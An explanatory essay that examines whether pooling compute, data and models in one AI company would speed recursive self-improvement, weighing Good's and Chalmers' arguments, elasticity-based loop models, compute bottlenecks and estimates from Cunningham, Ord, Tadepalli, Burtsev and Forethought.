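# Whether concentrating AI resources in one company could speed up recursive self-improvement

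## The claim and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then help develop the next ones. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1960s. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, when the companies that build the most capable models began handing parts of their own work to those models. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

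One argument about RSI concerns which company would get there first. It holds that a company with large stores of data, computing power and strong models under one roof will reach RSI sooner than companies that hold only some of these, and that its head start will then grow. The argument is a chain:

1. Pooling resources makes a company's AI research faster.
2. Faster research gives the company, at an earlier date, AI systems that can do AI research.
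3. Those systems build better researchers than themselves, which build better ones again, and a loop begins.
4. The loop carries the company so far ahead that rivals cannot catch up.

Each step needs its own evidence, because any one of them can fail while the others hold. For example, a company might automate most of its research, but three rivals might do the same within a few months. Several companies would then be running self-improvement loops, and none would have a lasting lead.

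### Good's argument

The idea that machine researchers would set off a runaway loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

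The passage conflates three things. Automated research means that a machine does the design work of human engineers. RSI means that the machine's successors also go on to design better machines. An explosion also requires that the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next, and Good's premises do not rule out shrinking gains.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identified the missing premise and called it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. He also described how it could fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, which is all Good required, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. If each generation added 10 percent instead, the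 twenty-fifth would be more than ten times as capable as the starting point.

Shrinking gains are common in practice. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. They add that a loop can also stall when a necessary input, such as computing power for experiments, stays scarce. Chalmers still thought that Good's gap could be filled. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond human ability. Whether AI research can keep improving machines for that long is an empirical question that Good's reasoning cannot settle.

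### What the terms mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has a loose and a strict sense. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the loose sense, which includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Tadepalli (2026) observes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that RSI in this sense has already begun. Anthropic uses the strict sense, which requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company says that nobody has achieved this and that it is not inevitable.

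Usage varies in the same way across the industry. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, found that some leading companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement as RSI, while others require full autonomy. Elon Musk used both senses together in March 2026, when he said that each Grok model from his company xAI already builds the next, and that full automation might arrive by the end of the year. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) did not spell out the acronym, and guessed that RSI was the company's new "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Two companies could agree on every fact about their laboratories and still disagree about whether RSI has started. Anthropic and OpenAI both call the autonomous version "full" RSI, which is a convenient way to distinguish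 the two senses.

Neither sense requires a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes RSI as something a whole research arrangement can do, made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. This matters for the argument about concentration because a research organisation needs chips, data and staff, while a lone program editing itself might need little from outside. It is therefore plausible that an organisation with more of these resources would improve faster.

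Cunningham and colleagues prefer the narrower idea of *self-sustaining acceleration* because "RSI" has become so ambiguous. It means that AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up when outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stop growing. The test is whether a company's progress would still accelerate if its chips and headcount were frozen. Rapid progress alone does not pass this test, because outside inputs have been growing too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Cunningham and colleagues judged from a rough calculation that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

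An *intelligence explosion* usually means very rapid, runaway growth in AI capability. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term to mean that AI-driven acceleration compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it mathematically, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Chalmers repeats a simple illustration of how this is mathematically possible, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term RSI. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by the end of which speed has doubled infinitely many times.

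A *singularity* in the strict sense is the date at which such a curve becomes infinite. Ord shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching such a date, so an explosion in the ordinary sense does not need a singularity. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, since something would break the pattern first. In looser use, the word means little more than change too fast to foresee. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that we are now in the singularity, but also notes that the industry has yet to achieve full RSI. Their remarks are not evidence of growth towards infinity or of self-sustaining acceleration.

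*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process and a singularity as the end state. This sequence is helpful but isn't a timetable, because RSI can run for years without producing an intelligence explosion.

### Pooling and share

"Concentration" is ambiguous too. It can mean pooling, where one company combines resources that separate companies used to hold, as happened when Musk's rocket company SpaceX merged with xAI. It can also mean that one company holds a larger share of the world total. An AI company that spends its revenue on chips faster than everyone else will raise its share without absorbing another company. Cunningham and colleagues think the first part of this process is plainly under way, with better models bringing in revenue that buys chips and data.

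A merger lets one company use its partner's data on its own machines, or its partner's machines for its own research, but it creates no new chips. The gain depends on whether each side had what the other lacked. A company's share of AI resources measures its position relative to its rivals. Its lead depends on how much more it has than they do, but its speed depends mainly on how much it has in total. If every AI company doubled its computing power tomorrow, all of them could do more research, but no company's share would change.

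Ownership is also an imperfect guide to what a company can use. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several colleagues are leaving Google to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning research. Axios reports that Google is supplying the new company with computing power, so it can use Google's chips without a merger.

### Three readings of "speed up"

The claim that concentration would speed up RSI could mean any of the following:

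- **(a) Earlier automation.** AI systems that can do AI research arrive sooner than they otherwise would.
- **(b) Faster progress.** The company's AI improves more quickly at every date, both before and after its research becomes automatic.
- **(c) Self-sustaining progress.** The company's progress comes to feed on itself, when with fewer resources it would not have done.

Suppose a company would have automated its research in 2030 but, with twice the chips, does so in 2029. If everything afterwards also happens a year early, the extra chips have only brought automation forward. Faster progress would mean more improvement each year throughout. That progress can still slow down, because ideas get harder to find even with twice the resources.

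An example from Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) shows the difference between faster and self-sustaining progress. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor by slowly pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. At first, each pull raised the neutron level to a new plateau. The last pull raised the number of new neutrons per neutron just above one, to 1.0006, and the level kept climbing by itself, doubling every two minutes. Extra resources could speed up AI research without making its progress self-sustaining, like the early pulls, or make it self-sustaining, like the last one.

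In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, progress sustains itself when each improvement raises the rate of further improvement more than proportionally. A larger stock of chips does not automatically make this happen, but it could if a shortage of chips had been weakening the loop. Self-sustaining progress is therefore the hardest of the three readings to establish, and it depends the most on where the bottlenecks are.

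Evidence for one reading is often no evidence for another. Fortune reports that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure is relevant to earlier automation because it measures how much work has passed to AI agents, but it doesn't measure how much faster the models improve as a result. A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, comes closer to measuring faster progress. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as would earlier have taken two, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio objects that such tests favour tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Even if the estimate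 is accurate, it cannot show that progress would sustain itself, because Anthropic's outside inputs were also changing.

### Who argues for and against

AI companies provide some of the support for the first step of the chain. Anthropic holds that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. It expects the pace under full RSI to depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods. If so, the company with the most computing power starts with an advantage.

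Ord's argument for a lasting lead is that RSI would widen the gap in capability between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If progress ran ten times as fast, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Both arguments start with someone who is already ahead, and neither gives a reason to think that pooling would put a company in that position.

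Sceptics dispute different steps of the claim. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided over whether recursive improvement is possible, and that many reject the idea of an explosion. Salvaggio doubts that current systems can do the research at all. He points to an experiment in which AI agents were given the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start over. Yudkowsky attributes a different objection to the economist Robin Hanson, without Hanson's confirmation. In this view, any single AI is small compared with an economy of billions of people, so the world's combined contributions to AI research would for some time outweigh whatever one system did for itself. Someone could make this objection while accepting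 that RSI is real, and deny only that one company would use it to pull far ahead.

Government contracts and surveillance work have two roles in the argument, as inputs to AI development and as ways to hold power. Contract revenue buys chips like any other revenue, and surveillance work may bring in data that competitors lack. On the second role, Anthropic names authoritarian surveillance of whole populations among the harmful uses of highly automated AI, and Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Evidence for one role is not evidence for the other. Records of where people travel can be valuable to police but nearly useless for teaching a model to do AI research, and a contract too small to affect a company's computing budget can still put its software inside a ministry.

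## How the self-improvement loop works and what extra resources change

A company's AI research can feed back into itself. Researchers find ways to train models with less computing power, so the company can train a more capable model on the same chips. That model then takes over some of the research work, which leads to further efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop that precisely distinguishes faster progress from self-sustaining progress.

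### The loop in steps

The starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the model, researchers produce improvements that add to a stock of technology. For AI, the stock is *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises as companies need less computing power to train a model of a given capability. If a new method halves the computing power needed to match last year's model, efficiency has doubled. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700.

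The size of the existing stock of discoveries affects how hard it is to make new ones. Earlier discoveries can make research easier by providing better tools, but they also use up the easy ideas. One of Tadepalli's examples is removing duplicate text from training data, an easy gain that can be made only once.

Cunningham and colleagues add two steps to Jones's model. First, higher efficiency and training compute (the computing power a company uses for training) together produce more capable AI. Second, more capable AI adds to the research effort, which until recently came almost entirely from people. That research improves efficiency further, which completes the loop.

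The strength of each step is its *elasticity*, the percentage by which its output rises when one of its inputs rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. Suppose that 1 percent more efficiency makes AI 2 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capability raises the yearly improvement in efficiency by 0.3 percent. A 1 percent gain in efficiency then raises the yearly improvement by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 percent. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it, because each step acts on the result of the one before. A single weak step can therefore make the whole loop weak, even if the other steps are strong. For example, if AI were useless for research, the product would be zero, however capable the AI was at everything else.

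Higher efficiency also affects research directly, because it brings better tools but leaves fewer unused ideas. This direct effect and the loop add up to the total elasticity, the percentage by which yearly improvement rises when the level of efficiency rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates by itself when the total is above 1. For example, an efficiency level of 100 might be rising by 50 a year, a growth rate of 50 percent, while staff and chips stay constant. If the yearly improvement has doubled to 100 by the time the level reaches 200, the growth rate is still 50 percent and the total elasticity is exactly 1. If the improvement has risen only to 80, the growth rate has dropped to 40 percent and the elasticity is below 1. If it has risen to 120, the growth rate has increased to 60 percent and the elasticity is above 1.

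### A rough measurement

To use existing data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors, whose product must exceed 1:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1.
2. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. In their units, an elasticity of 6.5 means that a tenfold rise in efficiency adds about 15 points.
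3. The response of research effort to capability is the amount that one more ECI point adds to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

To meet the condition, each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

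Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually added about 9 percent to productivity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, scores 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which gives a loop strength of 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6.

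A loop of this strength would not sustain itself, but it would still multiply the benefit of extra staff or chips by two and a half. Suppose a company permanently adds 1 percent to its research effort, which eventually makes efficiency 1 percent higher than it would have been. The better AI then contributes another 0.6 percent of effort, which brings 0.6 percent more efficiency, then 0.36 percent, and so on. These gains add up to 2.5 percent.

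The 0.6 figure could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. If the true gain were twofold, each ECI point would be worth about 4 percent and the loop strength would be only 0.3.

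Other evidence suggests a stronger loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anson Ho's estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when measured across every stage of model development. That would roughly double the return to research and lift the loop strength to about 1.2, above the threshold. The newest models could also be above the threshold even though the average is below it. The 9 percent gain per point is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is probably increasing. If it had risen steadily from zero, the latest point would be worth about 17 percent, more than the 15 percent required.

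The return to research is uncertain too, because AI companies do not publish how much of their research budget goes to using AI to do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, and if so, the return is below 1 unless efficiency has sped up too. The 6.5 figure measures how capability responds to training compute, so it applies to efficiency only if better methods help small and large training runs equally. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better methods have helped large runs more.

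Even a loop above the threshold may not stay there, because elasticities can change. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency would double and then stop rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider it likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than at others.

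### The loop after full automation

The loop would be simpler if AI did all the research. A company that doubled the efficiency of its AI could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort would rise in proportion to efficiency. The response of capability to efficiency and the response of effort to capability would then multiply to 1, and whether the loop crossed the threshold would depend only on the return to research. By this reasoning, automation can move a loop past the threshold even if research gets no easier.

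Chan and colleagues take their figures for this return from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the return stayed at this level and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling of efficiency would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

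However, the ranges around two of the three estimates extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues also warn that the data come from years when computing power grew rapidly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the chips, in which case the return would be lower for a company whose chips stayed constant. The estimates could instead be too low, because most of them ignore improvements made after a model's initial training.

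Tadepalli objects to a different feature of such models, the assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it can do per unit of computing power. Both have to improve quickly. If only the amount of research per unit of computing power improves, the tasks that still require humans limit the pace of research. If only the range of tasks grows, the same number of AI researchers has to cover more and more work.

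Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, and both must exceed 1. The return for the range of tasks is 3.45, well above 1. The return for output per chip is 1.07, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the true value could be above or below 1. In simulations that vary all of the inputs, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the historical data are not good enough to estimate one. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could stop the loop even if both returns exceed 1.

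### Speed and regime

None of these conditions includes the size of a company's resources. In Tadepalli's model, the number of staff and chips drops out of the calculation. A simple example shows how this can be true even though a company with more resources progresses faster.

Let A be efficiency, starting at 1, and let it increase each year at the rate

k × A^E

Here E is the total elasticity. The factor k covers everything that makes research faster at a given level of efficiency, including the number of chips and human researchers. Ord analyses this equation as the standard model of RSI. The table shows what happens when a company doubles k.

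| E | k | A after 2 years | A after 5 years | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 5.4 | 32 | Falls from 100% to 50% a year by year 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 19 | 243 | Falls from 200% to 67% a year by year 5 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 13 | Infinite | Rises without limit as year 5 approaches |
| 1.2 | 2 | 3,125 | Already infinite | Rises without limit as year 2.5 approaches |

With E at 0.8, the richer company reaches 243 after five years, while the poorer one reaches 32. Both companies' growth rates still fall over time. Doubling k makes the same progress happen twice as fast, so the richer company is in year 5 where the poorer one will be in year 10.

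With E at 1.2, the poorer company's progress runs away in year 5 even without extra resources, and doubling k brings that date forward to year 2.5. More resources therefore bring earlier automation and faster progress, but progress becomes self-sustaining only if E rises above 1.

For years, a company's speed of progress can give a misleading impression of which side of the threshold it is on. A company with k at 0.5 and E at 1.2 trails one with k at 1 and E at 0.8 for five years, when both reach an efficiency of 32. At that point the first company's growth rate is 100 percent a year and rising, while the second's is 50 percent and falling.

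The infinite values in the table depend on the equation's assumption that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In reality, a company has to train and test a new model first. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*, and shows that efficiency cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation took at least three months, progress could still be extremely fast, but efficiency would remain finite at any given date. Ord also points out that an equation about efficiency describes a growing supply of AI labour rather than rising intelligence. A company could improve both, so he regards this kind of model as something of a lower bound.

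Extra resources could change E indirectly, by removing a shortage that weakens one of the steps. If AI researchers had many good ideas but too few chips to test them, more capable AI would add little to progress. More chips would then strengthen the step from capability to research, as well as raising k. A shortage of data could weaken the step from efficiency to capability in the same way. If resources grow because the AI improves, for example because better models bring in more revenue, this creates another loop with its own elasticities. The argument for concentration therefore needs evidence of a shortage or another loop, beyond the size of the company's holdings.

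### Overlap in parallel research

Doubling a company's inputs may not even double k, because when more researchers work at the same time, some repeat each other's work and all spend more time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. Ord represents it with a parameter λ (lambda), which is at most 1. Doubling the computing power a company uses to run AI researchers multiplies k by 2 to the power λ.

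If λ is 0.6, doubling the computing power raises k by only about 50 percent. In the example with E at 0.8, efficiency after five years would be about 100 instead of 243. To double k, the company would need more than three times as much computing power.

Overlap also lowers E, because AI researchers, like human ones, duplicate more of each other's work as their numbers grow. In Ord's version of the equation, E equals 1 + λ − β, where β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.8, E is 1.2 if there is no overlap (λ = 1) and 0.8 if λ is 0.6. Overlap alone could therefore turn runaway progress into progress that slows down.

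Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. The estimates that Chan and colleagues use give an average λ of 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord and Tadepalli both rule out such values by assumption. A value this high is hard to reconcile with the common experience that researchers duplicate each other's work, and Tadepalli notes that growth data determine λ only in combination with the other parameters. The 1.4 average is therefore weak evidence that a particular company would more than double its progress by doubling its workforce.

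Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these models only on growth rates of a few percent a year. A jump to an enormous AI workforce would be far outside that range. Extra researchers also cannot start on some problems until earlier ones are solved.

### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also separates speed from self-amplification, using a different model. He defines a reproduction number for AI improvements, much like the one for infections in an epidemic. Three quantities determine it:

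- the gain, which is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research
- the fraction of that gain that survives testing and integration and reaches the next system
- the hardening of research, which is how much more difficult further progress becomes

The reproduction number is the research productivity gained from an improvement, times the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system, divided by how much harder further progress becomes. For example, suppose a small improvement makes research 6 percent more productive, half of this gain reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 2 percent harder. Half of 6 is 3, and dividing by 2 gives a reproduction number of 1.5. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

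A company with more staff or computing power does more research each year. Its improvements feed back sooner, but it also uses up the easier ideas sooner. In Burtsev's basic model, the two effects scale together, so the reproduction number stays the same. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold can be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

The length of the development cycle also limits how fast the loop can run. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months before an improvement benefits research, the effect of an improvement takes at least about ten months to double, however much research the company does. Halving the delay would halve this minimum to about five months. Once research is very fast, a company would gain more from shortening the cycle than from adding staff.

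In Burtsev's simulations, a feedback loop speeds up AI progress even below the threshold. Without feedback, his imaginary AI programme takes 24 years to reach human-level general intelligence and 96 years to reach superintelligence. Feedback that stays below the threshold throughout brings the first milestone forward by about 3 years and the second by about 22. In his most extreme scenario, they arrive after 4.5 and 4.95 years. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different cases, and nobody has measured it, so these dates are not forecasts. In every scenario the reproduction number ends up below 1, because he assumes that each research approach eventually stops producing new ideas. A major breakthrough could start another period of amplification.

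He does allow that computing power could affect the reproduction number if it helps more AI-generated results survive testing, strengthens the gain itself or shortens the cycle. As with E, resources change the regime only if they change how well the loop works.

Pooling could do this by improving the flow of knowledge. In Burtsev's extended model, several research organisations learn from each other, and the group can amplify its improvements even if no member could do so alone. For example, if two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone and each passes on improvements worth 0.2 to the other, the number for the pair is 0.9. If a merger raised the exchange to 0.4, the number would be 1.1, and the merged company would cross the threshold without any more chips. The same would happen if the companies stayed separate but shared more of their research. In Burtsev's illustrations,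 an open group of organisations moves from human-level AI to superintelligence in about 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories, even though he gives the open group 20 percent less research effort. He chose these inputs too, so the comparison illustrates a mechanism rather than a likely outcome.

### Three loops, and which one a company could close

All of these models describe improvements in software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds two loops that run through hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of the semiconductor industry and designs better chips, which make it possible to train better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and more chips. Forethought's rough estimates for each loop, once AI has taken over the work in it, are as follows:

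| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research and engineering | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Semiconductor research and design | Many months, to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining and transport | Years, to build new factories | About 80% | 10^5 times with energy on Earth |

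The hardware loops are slower but more likely to accelerate. Historically, each doubling of research spending on hardware has led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar, whereas the estimates for AI software range from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings. Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots could build twice as many robots, even if the robots never improved. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 90 percent if all three loops run together. These odds don't account for obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

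The software loop is the only one an AI company could close by itself. The company already has the models, the code and detailed records of how its researchers work, and it can use a better model as soon as it finishes training it. It would still have to buy chips and electricity, but the loop does not require either to improve. Forethought expects AI to automate this loop first, for similar reasons.

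The chip-technology loop depends on companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes machines for chip factories. Specialists pass much of their expertise to one another, and it is not available as training data. An AI company that designs its own chips controls one part of this loop but still needs other companies' factories. The chip-production loop is even harder for an AI company to control because it also includes mines, construction and advanced robots. An AI company could supply its models to chipmakers and benefit from the resulting better chips. But unless it had exclusive access to those chips, its rivals could buy them too, and the loop would speed up the whole industry.

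Pooling resources could matter more for hardware than for software, because a merger between an AI company and chipmakers would combine steps of the hardware loop that separate companies now control. Factories would still take time to build. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the software loop accelerates quickly but slows after roughly a thousandfold gain, and further acceleration comes from the hardware loops. A company that had automated all of its own research would then depend on its chip suppliers to keep accelerating, which is why it might want to merge with them.

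## What pooling computing power adds

An AI company can use the same chips for different kinds of work, and only some of that work speeds up its research. The benefit of extra chips therefore depends on how the company uses them and on what its research is short of.

### Four uses for the same chips

Suppose a merger gives a company another 100,000 chips. It could put them to any of these uses:

- Final training produces the model that the company releases or uses in its own work. A larger training run generally yields a more capable model.
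- Experiments test ideas before the company commits to a final run. Many are training runs themselves, at various sizes, whose results never reach customers.
- AI researchers need *inference compute*, the computing power for running a trained model. With more of it, a company can run more copies at once or let each copy work on a problem for longer.
- Customers need inference compute too. Serving them earns money for more chips, but a chip that is answering customers' questions is not available for research.

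Final training is the best-known use of computing power, but it takes only a small part of research spending. Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 with its own estimates of what the company's released models cost to train. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development that year, but only about $500 million of it on final training runs, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The other 90 percent paid for experiments, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is training material that AI models generate.

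That estimate covers one company in one year, and it depends on press reports. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since provided firmer totals. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their research spending in their prospectuses. Denain and Wu estimated how much of it went to final training:

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share for final training |
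|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain, because it falls to about 12 percent without the company's Hailuo video models. All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final training does, for example while engineers fix a failed job, so final training probably accounts for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

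Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026, has newer figures but divides them differently. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that training, research and internal use made up at least 66 percent of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, compared with at least 52 percent a year earlier. Anthropic does not disclose how it splits this part of the bill, so the prospectus cannot be used to confirm or update the 90 percent estimate for OpenAI.

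How much computing power it takes to run AI researchers is even less clear, but OpenAI reported that its coding agents' share of research compute rose a hundredfold. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it was at most 1 percent before the rise.

### When computing power is the bottleneck

Experimental compute is a bottleneck when a company has more good ideas than it can test and cannot make up for the missing tests by thinking harder. A simple formula shows what happens then:

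R = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

R is research effort, L is research labour (human and AI), and E is experimental compute. All three start at 1. (In the previous section, E stood for total elasticity.)

| Labour (L) | Experimental compute (E) | Research effort (R) | Rise in R from 1% more labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 2 | 3.92 | 0.02% |

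A hundred times as much labour less than doubles research effort. No matter how much labour it adds, the company still has to test its ideas on the same chips, so R stays below 2. Doubling the experimental compute raises this ceiling to 4, and R rises to 3.92 when L is 100. Extra chips therefore increase research effort much more at a company that has already automated its research. Doubling E adds 33 percent to research effort when L is 1 and 98 percent when L is 100.

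The last column of the table shows how much extra research a company gets from extra AI labour, which is one step of the self-improvement loop. With L at 100 and E at 1, this step is so weak that better AI hardly helps research. Doubling E makes the step twice as strong. This is the main way pooled computing power could change the strength of the loop as well as its speed.

However, the improvement is temporary. The strength of this step depends only on the ratio of labour to experimental compute, so if AI labour doubles again, the step is as weak as it was before the merger. The loop would stay strong only if the company's experimental compute grew as fast as its AI labour.

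A company could also raise the ceiling without a merger, by moving chips from AI researchers to experiments. Suppose it splits its research chips equally between the two, with L at 100 and E at 1. If it moves 80 percent of the AI researchers' chips to experiments, L drops to 20 and E rises to 1.8. Research effort then increases from 1.98 to 3.3, which is most of the gain it would get from doubling its experimental compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, predicted a similar split at a leading company, with about 35 percent of its chips used for experiments and 5 to 10 percent for running AI researchers.

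All of these results depend on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a company increases its ratio of chips to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to chips. The formula above has a σ of 0.5. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a value equivalent to about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, compared with twice as fast under the formula above. If σ is above 1, the speedup has no ceiling.

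### Whether labour can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies' choices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. Companies should have started using far more computing power per employee if chips and labour replace each other easily, but that ratio should have barely changed if research needs the two in fixed proportions.

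They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got opposite results from two ways of measuring computing power. When they used raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power. When they instead counted experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs, σ was −0.10. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the largest runs kept growing. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grew.

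In a company with a fixed stock of chips, automated labour could keep speeding up research if σ is above 1 and the return to research is high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that human researchers could have set it off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

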